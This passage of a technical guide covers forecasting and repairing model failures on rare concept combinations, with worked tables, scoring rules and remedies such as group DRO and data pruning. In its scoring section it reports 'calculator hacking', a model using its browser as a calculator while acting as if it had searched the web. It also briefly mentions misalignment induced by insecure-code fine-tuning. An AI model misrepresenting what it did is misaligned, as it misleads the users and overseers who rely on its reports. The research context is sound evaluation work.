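Turning a list of suspicious combinations into a forecast requires estimating how often each will come up in use, how likely the model is to fail on it, what the error will be and how much harm it would do.

### Writing the forecast

Suppose a company is about to release an app that names objects in photographs for blind users. Part of its forecast might look like this, with invented numbers:

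| Combination | Photos per million | Chance of failure | Predicted error | Harm per failure | Expected harm per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broom on a beach** | 20 | 30% | any wrong object | 1 | 6 |
| **Kettle in a bathroom** | 100 | 20% | "jug" | 1 | 20 |
| **Bleach in a fridge** | 10 | 40% | a drink | 100 | 400 |

The last column is the product of the frequency, the chance of failure and the harm. Bleach in a fridge should cause four failures per million photographs, the fewest of the three, but those failures matter most because someone might drink the bleach.

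The frequencies should reflect actual use rather than the training data. Recent photographs from a similar product are the best source, but they provide little information about very rare cases. If none of 100,000 sampled photographs shows bleach in a fridge, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million at the 95% confidence level.

Outsiders rarely have such samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a public substitute at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with OpenAI's own recent conversations, and by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

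A co-occurrence count is not itself a probability of failure, so the forecaster also needs a small pilot test or results from an earlier model. Williams and colleagues estimate the probability as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of failures in N trials. With no failures in 20 trials, the estimate is 2.4% rather than zero, which would be overconfident. The final score should exclude the pilot inputs.

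The forecast also needs a definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate the number of incidents. The estimates, and even the ratios between models, depended on whether outputs such as gibberish counted as failures. The app's makers would have to decide whether the output "bottle" counts as a failure when the bottle contains bleach.

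All of this should be settled before testing, preferably in public. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 along with the categories, the scoring rule and the measurement dates. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before seeing any results. They later found that they had miscopied a figure for a rival forecast as 74 cases per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made their own method look better by comparison. Because every version is on record, readers can see that the correction erased their method's small, statistically insignificant lead.

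### Choosing a predictor

The best starting point depends on what the forecaster can see:

| What is available | Start with | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| **Open training data, image model** | counts of single objects | PMI, where the model must name one object among others |
| **Open training data, factual questions** | documents that mention both subject and answer | counts of competing answers, and the model's confidence |
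| **Closed training data, open weights** | counts from a similar public dataset | compositional interference |
| **Closed training data and weights** | counts from a similar public dataset | an earlier model's failure rates |
| **A small fine-tuning set** | the four-cell grid | feature strength, and a trial run on a small model |

For a fine-tuning set, the developer should use feature strengths measured with the same training method, because strengths measured with probes often differ from those measured in fine-tuned models.

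### Scoring it

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who assigns every input the model's average failure rate is calibrated but hasn't identified any risky combinations.

The Brier score also rewards telling risky cases from safe ones. Suppose the app's makers forecast whether the model will fail on more than 10% of the photographs of each combination:

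| Combination | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bleach in a fridge** | 90% | yes (1) | 0.01 |
| **Broom on a beach** | 70% | yes (1) | 0.09 |
| **Kettle in a bathroom** | 60% | no (0) | 0.36 |
| **Piano in a garden** | 20% | no (0) | 0.04 |
| **Cat in a bath** | 10% | no (0) | 0.01 |

The average is 0.51 / 5 = 0.102. Answering 50% every time would give a worse score, 0.25.

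The Brier score can hide large mistakes in forecasts of rare failures. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21, but this error adds only about 0.0000001 to the Brier score. The researchers therefore reported errors as ratios, and for their main tests they used a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that happens.

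A forecast should also beat simpler ones. For GPT-5.4, the simplest alternative was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation scored better than this in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. It was most useful when rates had changed, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in eight.

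The obvious baselines for a forecast based on concept pairs are single-concept frequency, the model's confidence, and the guesses of an expert who has seen the combinations but not their counts. Each method should get the same number of inspections.

### Finding failures on a fixed budget

Lu and colleagues frame the practical problem as choosing which few combinations to test when a developer cannot test them all. They rank the combinations by predicted difficulty and plot the model's accuracy on the top k as k increases. A similar curve can show the share of all failures found by testing the top k. For a developer who can test only a fixed number of combinations, the point on that curve for that number is more useful than PR-AUC, which averages over many values of k.

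Suppose flagged pairs make up 2% of inputs and the model fails on 30% of them, compared with 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 inputs, the numbers are:

| | Inputs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| **Not flagged** | 9,800 | 490 | 5% |
| **All** | 10,000 | 550 | 5.5% |

A flagged input is six times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, but the flags catch only 60 of the 550 failures, or about 11%. Most failures come from unflagged inputs because there are so many more of them. The flags also barely improve the Brier score. Forecasting 30% for flagged inputs and 5% for the rest gives a score of 0.0508, compared with 0.0520 for forecasting 5.5% for every input.

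The value of the flags depends on what the developer does with them. A developer with time to inspect 200 inputs would find 60 failures by checking flagged inputs and about 11 by checking inputs at random.

If a reviewer always catches the failure, reviewing a flagged input is worthwhile when a failure costs more than 1 / 0.30 = 3.3 times as much as a review. For an unflagged input, the threshold is 1 / 0.05 = 20 times. The developer should therefore review nothing if the ratio is below 3.3, everything if it is above 20, and only flagged inputs in the wide range between them.

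They are also more useful when the failures they cover are unusually harmful. If each of those failures were ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the flagged 2% of inputs would account for 55% of the total harm.

But repairing every flagged combination would not make the model much more accurate overall. Even perfect repairs would leave 490 failures, an error rate of 4.9%. The flags would also add little if a list of rare single concepts already caught most of the same 60 failures.

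### Adding the missing examples

The most direct remedy is to add correctly labelled examples from the cells that the training data lacks. This worked for many pairs of text concepts and for the agent in CoinRun, but good counterexamples can be hard to make in bulk.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested training on edited photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with two misleading cues. In the original training data, the background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90%. A network trained normally was 98.9% accurate on similar data but only 66.5% on the worst group. Training on copies with randomly swapped backgrounds and watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

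Those edits were exact because Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy was only 78.9%. Across the datasets where Alavi could verify the result, just 14–43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the kind of background.

Edits that change the wrong thing are more dangerous. Alavi randomised only the backgrounds and then, in 5% of the edited images, swapped the bird for one of the other kind but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network learned from the faulty images that the bird was unreliable, while the watermark still predicted the label. A developer should therefore have a person check a sample of each type of edit before training on the edited images.

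### Why balancing every pair is infeasible

Rebalancing changes how often the model is trained on existing examples. In the pneumonia study, a developer could discard about 108,000 of the NIH X-rays without pneumonia to give both hospitals a pneumonia rate of 34.2%. That would keep every case of pneumonia but only 30% of the images. Breaking the link between pneumonia and the patient's age, or the scanner type, could mean discarding more images.

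Resampling quickly becomes harder as the number of concepts grows. Qu and Xie's word list has 236 million pairs, and thirty yes/no concepts have more than a billion possible combinations. Many combinations have no examples, so resampling can't fill them in. Even limiting only the most common single concepts can mean discarding much of the data. *PolyGen* (2026) generated 100 million captions, and 13.1 million were left after it removed duplicates and thinned out the common concepts.

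It is more practical in a narrow field. *MicroCLIP* (2026) trains on microscope images and treats each pairing of a cell structure with a cell line as one combination. An image whose combination has n examples stays in the training stream with probability

p = min(1, 5,000 / n)

So a combination with 50,000 images keeps about a tenth of them, and one with 3,000 keeps them all. This makes common pairs less dominant without making all pairs equally frequent.

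In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models to measure the effect of balancing the training data. Removing the correlation between gender and occupation from the data weakened that association in the models but did not eliminate it. When they also tried to remove correlations between gender and related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase", the association between gender and occupation became stronger again. They think the extra requirements competed with the original one because no weighting of the data could satisfy them all.

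A general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" largely disappeared even when only the last 10% of training used balanced data, but the association between gender and occupation weakened only in proportion to the time spent on balanced data. A developer who finds an association between concepts late may therefore need much more retraining than one who finds that a single concept is too common.

Balancing the training data tended to improve image classification and worsen retrieval, although better data filtering and a newer model design seemed to offset the harm. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) changes how much each concept contributes to an image generator's training loss instead of resampling the data.

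### Training for the worst group

An influential early remedy leaves the data alone and changes the goal of training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimised the loss of the worst one:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for its average loss on group g. The method, called *group DRO*, did little at first on two of three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, so even its worst group has almost no training loss left to reduce. It worked when the researchers stopped training early, before the network had memorised the data. These are the accuracies on the worst group in the test data:

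| | Normal training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| **Celebrities' hair colour** | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| **Sentence pairs** | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by a few points in exchange. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 6.7% when training stopped early without group DRO.

Group DRO needs the groups to be named in advance, and a co-occurrence audit can name them. It also needs examples of each group. The smallest group in Waterbirds had 56 images, but two cells in the Spanish code data have no examples. On a test that had four misleading cues and whose worst groups were nearly empty in training, Alavi found that group DRO reached only 34.4%, compared with 71.3% for edited images.

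Giving rare groups more weight has similar limits. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that it can lower worst-group accuracy late in training, and that combining it with discarding some common examples works better than either method alone.

### Removing a few examples

Discarding examples at random may be wasteful, because a few of them can cause most of the errors. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, drew a line across 100 training images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and added the same line to test images of another class. A network trained on this set misclassified nearly all of those test images as the first class when the 100 training images were the hardest for an earlier network to learn, but almost none when they were the easiest.

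The likely reason is that a network can classify an easy image from the object itself, whereas the line helps a lot with a hard image. This is a problem for forecasting, because the two training sets had identical co-occurrence counts but very different outcomes. An auditor who finds a coupling should therefore also check how hard the coupled examples are.

The same pattern appeared with photographs of celebrities. In the training data, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did, and the network then often misclassified women with glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses made a large difference, while removing the easiest 97% made none.

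If the coupling is weak, as here, a developer can remove the hardest examples in each class without knowing which ones contain the misleading concept. That would make the problem worse on Waterbirds, where the hardest images are mostly the counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land. There, the developer needs to know the groups and prune only within the common ones. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. Retraining only a network's last layer on balanced data did about as well on the worst group (90.2%) and kept a higher average (97.0%). On the sentence pairs, pruning reached 75.9%, below group DRO's 77.7%.

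When the goal of pruning is instead to shrink the dataset, existing methods can produce highly biased classifiers, as Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP*. It also seems important to prune before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that deleting the examples containing a misleading pattern after training, then training for as many rounds again, left the networks relying on the pattern about as much as before.

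### When one repair exposes another failure

A repair can improve the worst group and still harm others. In Alavi's bird photographs, randomising the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising only the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading.

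Alavi explains this with a simplified model that adds the weight of each cue pointing to the right answer and subtracts the weight of each misleading one. The model is right if the total is positive. Suppose the bird has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the watermark 2.5. When only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the model is right. If training removes the background's weight, the total becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the model is wrong, because the background, though a spurious cue, had been offsetting the watermark.

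The worst case, with both cues misleading, improves from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a cue never makes the worst case worse, and that every group is classified correctly once the bird's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining cues. A developer should therefore start with the strongest coupling and doesn't have to fix every one.

The side effects can be large when many couplings remain. In a test with eight artificial cues in pictures of cats and dogs, Alavi removed four of the cues, and accuracy on images where only the other four were misleading fell by an average of 42 points.

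Standard checks of a repair can miss this. According to the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, they mainly confirm that a model avoids the known cues, not that it uses the right ones. They can also miss the context-dependent misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after mixing insecure code with other data, which persisted even when the insecure code was only 5% of the data.

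After a repair, the developer should issue a new forecast that covers the cells nobody tried to fix, and test it on inputs that were not used to choose the repair.
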